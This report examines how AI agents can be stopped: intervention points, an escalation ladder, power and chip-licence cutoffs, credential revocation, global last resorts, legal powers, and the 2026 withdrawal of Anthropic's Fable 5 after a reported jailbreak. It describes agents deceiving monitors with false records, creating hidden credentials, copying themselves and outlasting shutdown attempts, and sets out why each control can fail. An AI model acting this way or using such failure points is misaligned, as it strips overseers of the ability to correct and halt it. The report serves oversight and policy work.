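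EleutherAI suggests that developers could use older, better-understood systems instead of their newest ones to build new AI. This would slow them down somewhat, and rivals might not do the same. But if they ever had to stop the newest system, they would have a working fallback, so they would lose less by stopping it.

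## Stopping a system that runs in many places at once

Even when people are willing to stop an agent, the order has to reach it, and an agent seldom runs in one place. The wholesaler's purchasing agent might consist of a model in its developer's data centre, a program on a rented server, and accounts with a bank, an email provider and the warehouse. Perez points out that the model can't act without the program. To send an email, the model produces text requesting one, and the program that holds the email account sends it. Ordinary measures such as cancelling a password or closing a connection will therefore block the action, whatever the model produces. But different firms control these parts, and no single halt stops all of them.

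### Six places to halt an agent

Suppose the wholesaler's managers decide at 2 p.m. to stop the agent. It has already sent 40 orders that day and told the bank to pay a new supplier at 5 p.m. Perez lists six places where someone could stop the agent.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt achieves | What keeps going |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's provider | The model produces nothing new | Instructions it has already given |
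| Connections to tools and services | The firm using the agent | The agent loses one way to act | The program, which may try again or use another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | The firm or its cloud provider | The program stops | Any copy that starts up elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The model stops answering | The program and the requests it has already sent |
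| The chips | The chip maker or a regulator | The system loses computing power | Chips already in use, since export controls cover only who can get them |
| The electricity | The utility or the data centre | The machines in one place stop | Everything the agent has done elsewhere |

The managers can close the tool connections themselves. This is probably the best place to start, because it prevents new actions and leaves the records intact. But they have to close every one. If they block the bank and leave email open, the agent can still ask a clerk in the accounts department to make the payment.

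Shutting down the program's server is more thorough but may not last, because many cloud services restart a failed program automatically.

The model's provider can stop the model from answering one customer. If it shuts down the servers instead, it also cuts off everyone else who relies on them. In both cases the customer's program keeps running. It can finish the instructions it has already received from the model, and some programs can switch to another company's model.

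The wholesaler does not control the chips and can cut power only to equipment on its own premises. Cutting power may also corrupt the records that investigators need.

Perez adds that the OpenAI incident revealed another place to intervene, the channel agents use to communicate with one another. In that incident, the channel was a shared store of software components that the agents were supposed to read but not change. Closing it would have left each agent running but made it much harder for them to work together.

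The order in which operators stop things matters too. Perez compares this to shutting down a chemical plant, where cutting the power mid-reaction can cause the accident the operators wanted to prevent, so they follow a fixed sequence. The wholesaler might first freeze payments, then close the other connections, save the records, stop the program and cancel its credentials. It would skip some of these steps only if the agent was doing serious damage every minute.

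### What every halt leaves behind

Halting an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Its messages and payments are on other people's computers, and those people may not know that it has been stopped. The suppliers will keep filling the 40 orders, and the bank will pay the new supplier at 5 p.m. unless someone at the wholesaler knows about the payment and cancels it. If a supplier uses its own AI agent, that agent may already have booked lorries and ordered materials.

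The agent's changes to the wholesaler's own records also remain. The firm could restore last night's copy of its warehouse database, but that would erase the day's delivery records along with those changes.

The aftermath of halting a system can be more serious than the halt itself. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent that controls a country's energy supply diverts electricity to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that provide most of the drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover, and people have no other supply in the meantime.

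Firms can make actions easier to reverse by delaying them. If the bank held each of the agent's payments for an hour, the firm could stop the agent at 2 p.m. and cancel every payment it had ordered since 1 p.m. The firm would also need a list of everything the agent had sent or changed, stored where the agent couldn't edit it. The delay would be a nuisance for urgent orders, so the firm might apply it only to large payments and payments to new suppliers.

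### The escalation ladder

When the firm using an agent can't or won't stop it, others may have to. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) arranges the possible responses in the United States into six levels of escalation. Cutting off the electricity comes last because it is the most costly and least precise.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
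| 1 | Detect and monitor | The developer or the firm using the system | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily or cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
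| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Network companies and the data centre | Many private companies have to act, and one missed connection is enough |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the electricity grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

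Colgan and colleagues find signs that agents under test could already defeat the first rung. They also note that agents have obtained and used credentials their operators didn't know about, which weakens the second rung.

People will overestimate the ladder's safety if they treat each rung as an independent chance to succeed. If each of the first five rungs failed one time in five, and the failures were independent, all five would fail together once in 3,125 cases. But a capable system could cause several failures at once, for example by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown while feeding them false records. Colgan and colleagues argue that a hostile system would try to arrange this combination. The chance that all five fail could then be much closer to one in five.

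An invented case illustrates the problem. A medium-sized firm licenses a developer's model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins to take payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring doesn't detect this because the agent has supplied it with false records. Cancelling the agent's known credentials doesn't stop it, because it has created others and nobody has a complete list. The developer can't stop it either, because the licence gives the developer no control over the modified agent or the machines it runs on.

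The data centre's operator could still switch those machines off. If it refused, a court could order it to, but that would take time. The agent in this case is only moderately capable and runs on hardware that people can identify. Colgan and colleagues chose such a case because in an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might ignore the legal obstacles.

Much of the trouble in the example began with the licence. The developer could have insisted on a way to disable the modified model, and the firm could have kept its records outside the agent's reach. But a firm that accepted a licence with a disabling condition would depend on a supplier that could shut down its business.

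### Cutting the power

In simple cases, someone can stop an AI system by unplugging a cable. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who calls a local cutoff switch "probably technically trivial" for this reason. Vermeer thinks local measures could be enough for the kinds of incidents seen so far. But they only work if people know where the system is running and whoever controls the building cooperates.

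Switching the power off from outside the building is much harder, because data centres are designed to keep running when the grid fails. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* describes what seems to be one of these events, near Washington, when data centres using 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup power within about 30 seconds of a power line going down. Lights flickered as far away as Chicago. A government that cut off a large group of data centres at once could therefore disturb everyone else's power supply, while the AI system might keep running without interruption.

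The US government already relies on data centres' ability to run without the grid. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that more grid power was left for air conditioning, according to *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026).

Generators eventually run out of fuel, but perhaps too late. If a data centre has enough for 48 hours, cutting its grid connection could add two days to *A*, the time to act. In the unskilled version of the wholesaler example, the firm had two days before the harm became permanent. Officials could stop fuel deliveries or send someone to switch off the generators, but anyone who can get into the building to switch off the generators could also switch off the machines.

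Some new data centres may not depend on the grid at all, so a utility could not shut them down by cutting their power. New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026) describes a campus in Utah where Caterpillar is installing 4 gigawatts of gas generators, more than the city of Austin uses.

To cut the power to an AI system, people first have to find the right building. In July, Hugging Face closed its systems to the attackers without knowing whose agents they were, so it couldn't stop them at their source. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants played US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, one of the main needs was to work out who was responsible. Even when people find the right building, cutting its power could also shut down many other companies' machines, some of which may serve hospitals or banks.

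Colgan and colleagues conclude that US officials couldn't lawfully cut an escaped system's power fast enough, and that the grid is "at best a weak backstop". If the companies involved won't act, the realistic route is through the courts, though their powers are a separate problem.

### Copies and published weights

A system is harder to find when it can run in more places. Colgan and colleagues point out that inference needs much less computing power than training, so the sites that could run a model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it.

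A rough calculation shows how large the difference is. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six calculations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, and inference at about two per weight for every token of output. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations.

A data centre that trains the model in 100 days performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second, at 2 × 10¹² calculations per token, needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The same data centre could run nearly 140,000 such agents at once, or about 14,000 if it used its chips only a tenth as efficiently for inference as for training. A government that watched every site large enough to train the model would still miss most of the sites that could run it.

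An agent can spread in two ways, which call for different responses. It may start more copies of its program on other servers, all sending requests to the same model. If the model's provider can recognise these copies, it can cut them all off. Or someone, perhaps the agent, may copy the model's weights and run the model on other machines. The provider then has no control over the copied model.

Developers can slow the copying of a model's weights by limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them. At one byte per weight, the trillion-weight model fills a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send over a connection that carries a billion bits a second. With a limit of 10 million bits a second, it takes more than nine days, though the extra time helps only if someone notices the transfer. Text takes up very little space, so a limit could leave room for the model's ordinary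 answers, but a popular service would need a higher one.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them. It can remove the download page, but anyone who has a copy can keep running it, change it and pass it on. On Perez's list, whoever runs each copy then controls the model and its servers. Publication can also help defenders. When commercial models refused to help investigate the attack on Hugging Face, the company ran a model on its own computers, where no outside provider could switch it off.

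There is little evidence on whether models can set up copies of themselves, and it is going out of date quickly. Agents couldn't do this reliably in February 2026. The later break-ins by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra showed a skill that would help an agent reach other machines, but that test didn't measure self-copying. Colgan and colleagues wrote in an October footnote that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, but they cited no test there. They accept that a shutdown is unlikely to work on an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order the shutdown.

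If an agent can copy itself repeatedly, stopping most of the copies may not be enough. Suppose the number of copies doubles every day, and people then shut down a share *s* of them. The number is multiplied by 2(1 − *s*) each day, so it falls only if people shut down more than half of the copies each day. Starting from ten copies, shutting down 40% a day leaves 12 after the first day, while shutting down 60% leaves 8. Slowing the copying would help as much as finding copies faster. If the number doubled only every two days, shutting down 40% a day would be enough.

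### Permissions, credentials and identifiers

The simplest remedy is to give an agent narrow permissions, so that it can use only the tools and data its job requires and needs a person's approval for certain actions. Perez notes that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes a standard list of software risks, counts "excessive agency" among the main risks of applications built on language models. Narrow permissions reduce the damage an agent can do before someone stops it, but they don't halt an agent that is already running.

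For spending, the benefit is easy to calculate. If an agent can spend at most *r* an hour, it can't spend more than

*r* × (*N* + *D* + *A*)

between the start of the harmful activity and the stop. In the worst version of the wholesaler example, the firm took 48 hours to notice, decide and act. With a limit of £5,000 a day, the agent could spend at most £10,000 in that time, however skilled it was, provided that it couldn't raise the limit or use another account. Narrow permissions are available now, but they make agents less useful, and staff who are tired of approving requests may simply widen them.

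A firm can cut off an agent by withdrawing its credentials, without having to find the machine it runs on. A short-lived credential might last 15 minutes, after which the agent has to request a new one from an issuing service. If the firm blocks renewal, the agent loses its access within 15 minutes, and in half that time on average. Cancelling a credential immediately is faster, but a bank, email provider or database may go on accepting it unless it checks with the issuing service every time the agent makes a request.

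Cloud services already use both methods, and companies have begun to sell versions for agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft. An operator can use it to halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company promises that the halt will stay in force "even if the agent tries to evade it".

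That promise can't cover credentials the product doesn't know about, such as ones the agent has found or created elsewhere. The second rung failed this way in the case Colgan and colleagues describe. A firm can reduce the risk by forbidding agents to create credentials, or by tying each new credential to the one used to create it, so that cancelling the original cancels them all. Central control is also risky, because a fault in the issuing service could lock out every agent at once, and an intruder who took it over could let any agent in.

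Identifiers for agents would help people outside the firm intervene. Perez cites work by Alan Chan and colleagues on giving AI systems IDs. If each agent attached an identifier to its requests, a website that noticed suspicious behaviour could block only that agent and tell its operator. With such identifiers, Hugging Face might have learned within hours that the intruders came from OpenAI.

But agents breaking into a company have no reason to identify themselves. Identifiers would work against them only if services refused requests without one and agents couldn't forge or borrow one. That would require many companies to adopt the same system. It would also put pressure on people to prove they weren't agents, and a permanent identifier could let companies track everything a person's agent did. One compromise is to give websites a different code for each agent and let only a trusted registry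 link the code to its owner. The registry would hold a lot of private information, and could exclude people from much of the internet by refusing to register them.

### Chips that need a licence

A control built into the chips could stop a system whose operator was unwilling to help. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would need an "operating license". A security module in each chip would let it run only while it had a valid key, which someone would have to renew periodically. A 2025 paper by James Petrie covers off-switches embedded in AI chips, and a 2026 survey by Samar Ansari examines which hardware controls are feasible. Another 2025 paper, by Petrie and Onni Aarne, describes built-in software that would keep a chip working only with occasional approval from the manufacturer or a regulator.

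The licensing body would hold a secret signing key, and each chip would contain the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. The chip would send a random number, the body would sign a licence containing that number and an expiry time, and the chip would check the signature before continuing. The random number would prevent anyone from reusing an old licence. The body could stop a chip by withholding its next licence, so nobody would need to enter the building and backup generators would make no difference.

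The length of a licence determines how quickly chips can be stopped and how much damage a fault would do. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre in Berkeley, suggested to Hall that a chip might need a message every minute. The table compares this with longer periods, assuming that renewals are spread evenly over time and that chips renew only when their licences expire.

| Licence lasts | Average wait for a stop | Longest wait | Chips halted by a one-hour fault in the licensing service |
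|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 1 minute | All |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | About 4% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | About 0.1% |

A one-minute licence would stop chips fast enough to respond to a cyberattack, but a short fault in renewing licences would also stop every hospital and bank that relied on the chips. A 30-day licence would be too slow for most emergencies. Chips could renew well before expiry to survive short faults, though they would then take longer to stop when someone withheld the licence.

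The technology isn't ready for this use. According to Axios, versions of it exist, but the think tank says they would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to get round them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to ensure that all of them included the mechanism. Chips already in use would be unaffected unless their makers could add something similar through software. If the world's computing power doubled every year and every new chip required a licence, the older chips would provide at most an eighth of the total after three years. That would still be enough to run a great many agents, because inference needs so little computing power.

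The switch would also become a target. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, which they discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An attacker could steal the key for signing chip licences and keep dangerous systems running, or disable the licensing service and halt everyone else's systems.

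A chip can be licensed without revealing what it is computing. But to stop a dangerous system without halting far more chips than necessary, the licensing body would have to know which chips were running it. That could require reporting each chip's location, owner or computations, which companies would regard as trade secrets and their customers would regard as private.

Whoever issued the licences would gain enormous power over companies and countries that depend on AI. Sharing that power among several bodies would help, but the number of signatures needed for each renewal would matter as much as the number of bodies. Suppose three countries supervise the licences. If all three have to sign, any one of them can halt the chips, perhaps to hurt a rival. If one signature is enough, the chips stop only when all three refuse, so a system that could influence one government could keep itself running.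 If two signatures were required, no country could stop the chips or keep them running on its own.

### Global last resorts

If a dangerous system had already spread around the world, local measures might not be enough. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. It argues that the impossible cases call for immediate investment in resilience to limit what an AI system could attack.

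In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three last-resort measures against a hypothetical AI system that was spreading worldwide and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He considered only measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice, and judged none of the three reliable.

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, where they would produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. Each explosion would create a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take around 150 explosions, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover. The machines in data centres might survive, because a metal-sided building without windows would cut the pulse's strength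 tenfold. If the power grid failed, people could lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight the system. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

The second option is to shut down the internet, which was built to keep working when parts of it fail. Vermeer considered three ways to do this:

- Disrupting the system that directs traffic between networks would require control of nearly all the largest network companies at once, and most of them are probably outside the United States.
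- Shutting down the main servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses would be easier, because nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.
- Physically disconnecting the network would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchange points and the main groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

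Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the system. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine, and organise this without the internet. Meanwhile, the loss of connections could disrupt payments, emergency services and the control of power stations.

Vermeer's third option is to send other AI programs after the rogue system. One type, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the system needed. Another would find and delete the system's copies. This second type might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue system had only the machines it could break into. But a program that could beat such a system might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too. Vermeer considers these programs somewhat more promising than the other two options, though nobody has shown that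 they would work.

He judged worldwide measures to be poor options when taken alone and in a hurry. He did not assess local ones, such as cutting power to particular data centres, but thought they would often be better when people could identify the targets. Governments and network companies could also create another option by agreeing in advance on what each would disconnect and how they would contact one another. They could then make many local cuts together and leave more of the world's communications working.

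## Who has the legal power to order a stop

The legal right to halt an AI system and the practical means to do it may belong to different people. A data centre's operator can switch off a customer's machines, but may break a contract by doing so. A minister may be entitled to order a stop but not know where the machines are. Perez divides the power to stop any technology into four questions: what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts in deciding. These questions are easy to answer for an escalator, but not for the wholesaler's purchasing agent.

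| Question | Escalator | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | The moving steps | The model, the program or its accounts, which different firms control |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone nearby | The wholesaler, for its own use; the model's provider, if the contract allows; possibly a court or regulator |
| What evidence is enough? | Someone is in danger | Unsettled, because a growing share of trade may just be good business |
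| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | Mostly the developer's, because the wholesaler can't inspect the model |

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He used 80 of them to develop his classification rules. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. For each incident, they recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

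In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 ended in one of five ways.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own decision | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a regulator or government | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cutoff built into the system | 32 | 13% |

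In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day, after it began posting racist messages. In 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded every Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes, on preliminary evidence. In 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro. The built-in cutoff, which most people imagine when they hear "kill switch", was the rarest kind of stop.

The 80% figure depends on a strict definition of a stop, which excludes withdrawing a system after the harm is complete. This definition is hard to apply consistently. A shopping mall's security robot ran into a small child and resumed its patrol, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. The study doesn't count this as a stop, although it does count Uber's suspension of its driverless tests after a car had killed a pedestrian.

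In 340 of the 972 cases where nobody stopped the system, somebody could have. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the legal authority was missing in 506 cases and the technology in 126. Perez's figures below show how this pattern changes with the system's independence. Some of the counts are worked out from his percentages.

| Kind of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
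|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

When no stop was available for an agentic system, the gap was technical in 30 cases and legal in only 5. A law that only gave officials the power to order a stop would often have achieved nothing, because nobody had built a way to carry out the order. But in the largest group of agentic cases, 47 in all, a stop was available and nobody used it, a problem that new legal powers or technical controls would not have fixed.

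"Agentic" here covers any system that pursues an objective over several steps with little supervision. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents. The study therefore provides little evidence about the kind of system that broke into Hugging Face, and its data end before that attack.

Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025 the Grok chatbot began raising the same political topic in unrelated answers, and its operators' first attempts to correct it failed. Neither case looks like an attempt to gain influence.

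### How reliable the study is

The two models agreed on whether AI was central in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their scores were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. This measure tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but the feasibility results are still the least reliable. The hardest distinction was between a stop that nobody used and one that nobody had provided. The models disagreed on this in 273 of the 972 cases without a stop, and Perez counted those that no other rule settled as unused. The 47 may therefore be somewhat too high.

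Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Perez reviewed 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or important, and changed 5 of them.

As Perez acknowledges, the finding that legal authority was usually missing depends heavily on how deepfakes and similar material that spreads through online platforms are classified. One coding rule treated these cases as legal gaps, on the ground that nobody had a duty to remove the material. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 were counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. If they were left out, it would be 67%.

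The finding that 80% of incidents involved no stop is more reliable. Perez resolved doubtful cases against his own argument, and the opposite choice would raise the figure to about 86%. Among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically, it was 82.6%. We still can't use it to estimate how often people stop dangerous AI in general, because a stop that prevents harm seldom reaches a database of harms.

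### Powers that courts and regulators already have

Colgan and colleagues concluded that the courts are the realistic way to force an unwilling company to act. Judges and regulators have some useful precedents, mostly about ordinary software and data.

Regulators can order a company to destroy a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models built from pictures it had collected without proper consent. In a later case the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete similar models and stop using facial recognition in its shops for five years. But the main proof of deletion in such cases is the company's own sworn statement. A model's weights are easy to copy, and further training can make a copy hard to recognise.

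Courts can also issue orders against people they can't identify. An English court granted an injunction to stop unknown defendants from spreading intimate pictures taken from a missing phone. A similar order might have been useful to Hugging Face, which didn't know who was attacking it, but someone would still have had to find the attackers to enforce it.

A company can obey an order in a way that defeats its purpose. When a US court told Apple to let apps link to outside payment pages, Apple charged a commission on those payments and added a warning screen that the court found was designed to discourage users. The court held Apple in contempt, but only after further litigation. An AI company ordered to restrict an agent would find this even easier if no one else understood how the agent worked.

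Some stops require many firms to act together, and there may be nobody with the power to compel them all. The Conficker worm, malicious software that began spreading in 2008, could be contained only with help from antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers. A participant in that effort later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A similar problem arises with the firms that share a modern AI agent, since Perez found no law that obliges them to cooperate in stopping it.

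### What AI laws require

Perez also examined 40 AI laws, standards and company policies, and found that seven had binding requirements about stopping. Thirteen of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which has such a requirement. Even if those 13 are counted as one, the total is only seven out of 28. He left out laws on existing activities that now involve AI, such as driving, so a regulator may have powers over a robotaxi that don't appear in this count.

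The seven laws differ in who can act and in what has to happen first.

| Law | Who acts | What sets it off | What they can or must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 14 | The user organisation's overseer | The overseer's judgement | Use a "stop" button or similar procedure, which the provider must build into a high-risk system |
| EU AI Act, article 26 | The organisation using a high-risk system | Reason to think that following the instructions may still create a risk | Suspend its own use and tell the provider and the authorities |
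| EU AI Act, article 93 | The European Commission | The Commission's judgement | Make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Request an emergency shutdown, which the recipient must carry out unless it has good cause not to |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister | A breach of the Act's duties, found by an investigation | Order the company to end the breach |
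| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers and providers, and state agencies | A serious incident | Suspend or recall the system, or require this |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Regulators | Refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | Order the company to suspend the service |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | The provider | A major security threat | Limit or stop the service and keep records |
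| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider | A licensee disables the labelling of AI-made content | Revoke the licence within 96 hours |

Only the EU Act, the older Korean Act and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a running AI system. The other laws apply to a service, or to one customer's right to use a system that keeps running for everyone else.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button that brings them "to a halt in a safe state", but it doesn't define a safe state or allow any public authority to press the button. A hospital that suspends a system under article 26 stops only its own use of it. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its legal provider and takes on the provider's duties, even if another firm still runs the underlying model and is better placed to stop it.

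Neither the button requirement nor the duty to suspend applies yet. An amendment has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Even once the rules apply, they may work too slowly to stop an attack. A national authority that finds a risky system breaking them can give the company up to 15 working days to fix or withdraw it, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically took less than 16 hours to compromise the British government's hardest test network.

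The Commission's power under article 93 is stronger, because a developer that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power covers a model's availability on the market, but recalling a model wouldn't cancel orders an agent had already placed.

South Korea has the broadest emergency power, but the minister can only recommend that companies build in an emergency shutdown. An agency could therefore send a valid request to a company that has no way to carry it out. Perez also doubts that a power held by every central agency would work in a real emergency, since no particular agency is responsible for using it. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities in the most detail, but its main powers apply only after a serious incident has occurred.

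California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, but give no one the power to halt a system. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers normally have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. The current version of New York's law takes effect in January 2027. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The two laws are among the few that describe a system working against its overseers, but neither specifies what the official who receives the report should do.

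No federal AI law grants the power to order a stop. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for government access to powerful models before release. Under its terms, the scheme can't be read as a licensing requirement. In September the White House and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on controls and audits, which doesn't mention halting a system. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover delaying development or release, but none provides for stopping a model already running.

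Almost all these rules rely on what the regulated company knows and chooses to report. Under the EU Act, an organisation that discovers a serious incident has to tell the system's provider before it tells the authorities. Airlines and railways also know more than their regulators, but independent investigators can question them. AI companies face less independent investigation, and their own knowledge may become less dependable. Anthropic acknowledges in its safety policy that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind its risk assessments while being highly capable of deception, and it calls for very high standards of evidence in that case. Perez points out that this is a weak defence against a system that can tamper with the evidence.

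### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export law to force Anthropic to withdraw two leading AI models it had released on 9 June. They were the same model with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public and blocked many requests about cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer limits and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations.

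Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to give information about cyberattacks that it should have withheld. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials on 11 June. Nolan adds that the administration reportedly feared unauthorised access from China.

Accounts of the next day differ. Digital Today, citing a Politico report, says that the administration gave Anthropic 24 hours to withdraw the models voluntarily and that the company refused. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said officials called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, allowed 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat.

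The formal order came from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), who had been sending Fable 5 a test message every minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

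The stop took about four and a half hours from the letter and roughly a day and a half from Amazon's warning, which is fast for a government. It was also an easy case, since the models ran on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, the company obeyed, and nobody suggested that the models resisted. A letter to the developer would not have stopped an agent with copies on unknown machines.

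Customers had no time to prepare. Anthropic said it was recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. Its older models kept working, and Willison received an error message with instructions to use one of them, so most users had some substitute. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) still described the loss as "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers. The think tank CEPA argues that the order hurt security specialists who were using the models to defend against attacks, and that it angered Europeans, who lost a service because of a decision made in Washington.

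Access returned in stages:

- On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
- On 30 June it lifted the export controls.
- On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, almost 19 days after withdrawing it.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about weaknesses in their safeguards. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

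### Was the order justified?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side, as reported in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He said a trusted partner had shown that people could get round the model's safeguards and make a cyber weapon usable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after it refused. He accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Administration officials also told Axios that Anthropic had failed to honour the new executive order (*They screwed us*, 2026).

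Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and had caused no known harm. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that if models were generally withdrawn over such findings, nearly every new release in the industry would halt. The company later tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

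The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of how serious the weakness was, though much of it comes from the company's own tests. The government published no detailed findings of its own. Officials may have had information about China that they couldn't release, but then nobody outside government could judge whether it justified the order. War on the Rocks describes the main failure as the lack of any trusted process for assessing such a claim and choosing a proportionate response.

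The legal basis was also doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the order relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, yet it applied to foreigners from everywhere. The government also had to treat a conversation with a model as an export. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as one, but a customer who asks a model a question receives only an answer, not the weights or code. The Commerce Department could argue that people can train a copy of the model on a large number of its answers. But the same rules exempt finished software, even when someone could laboriously work out how it was made. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

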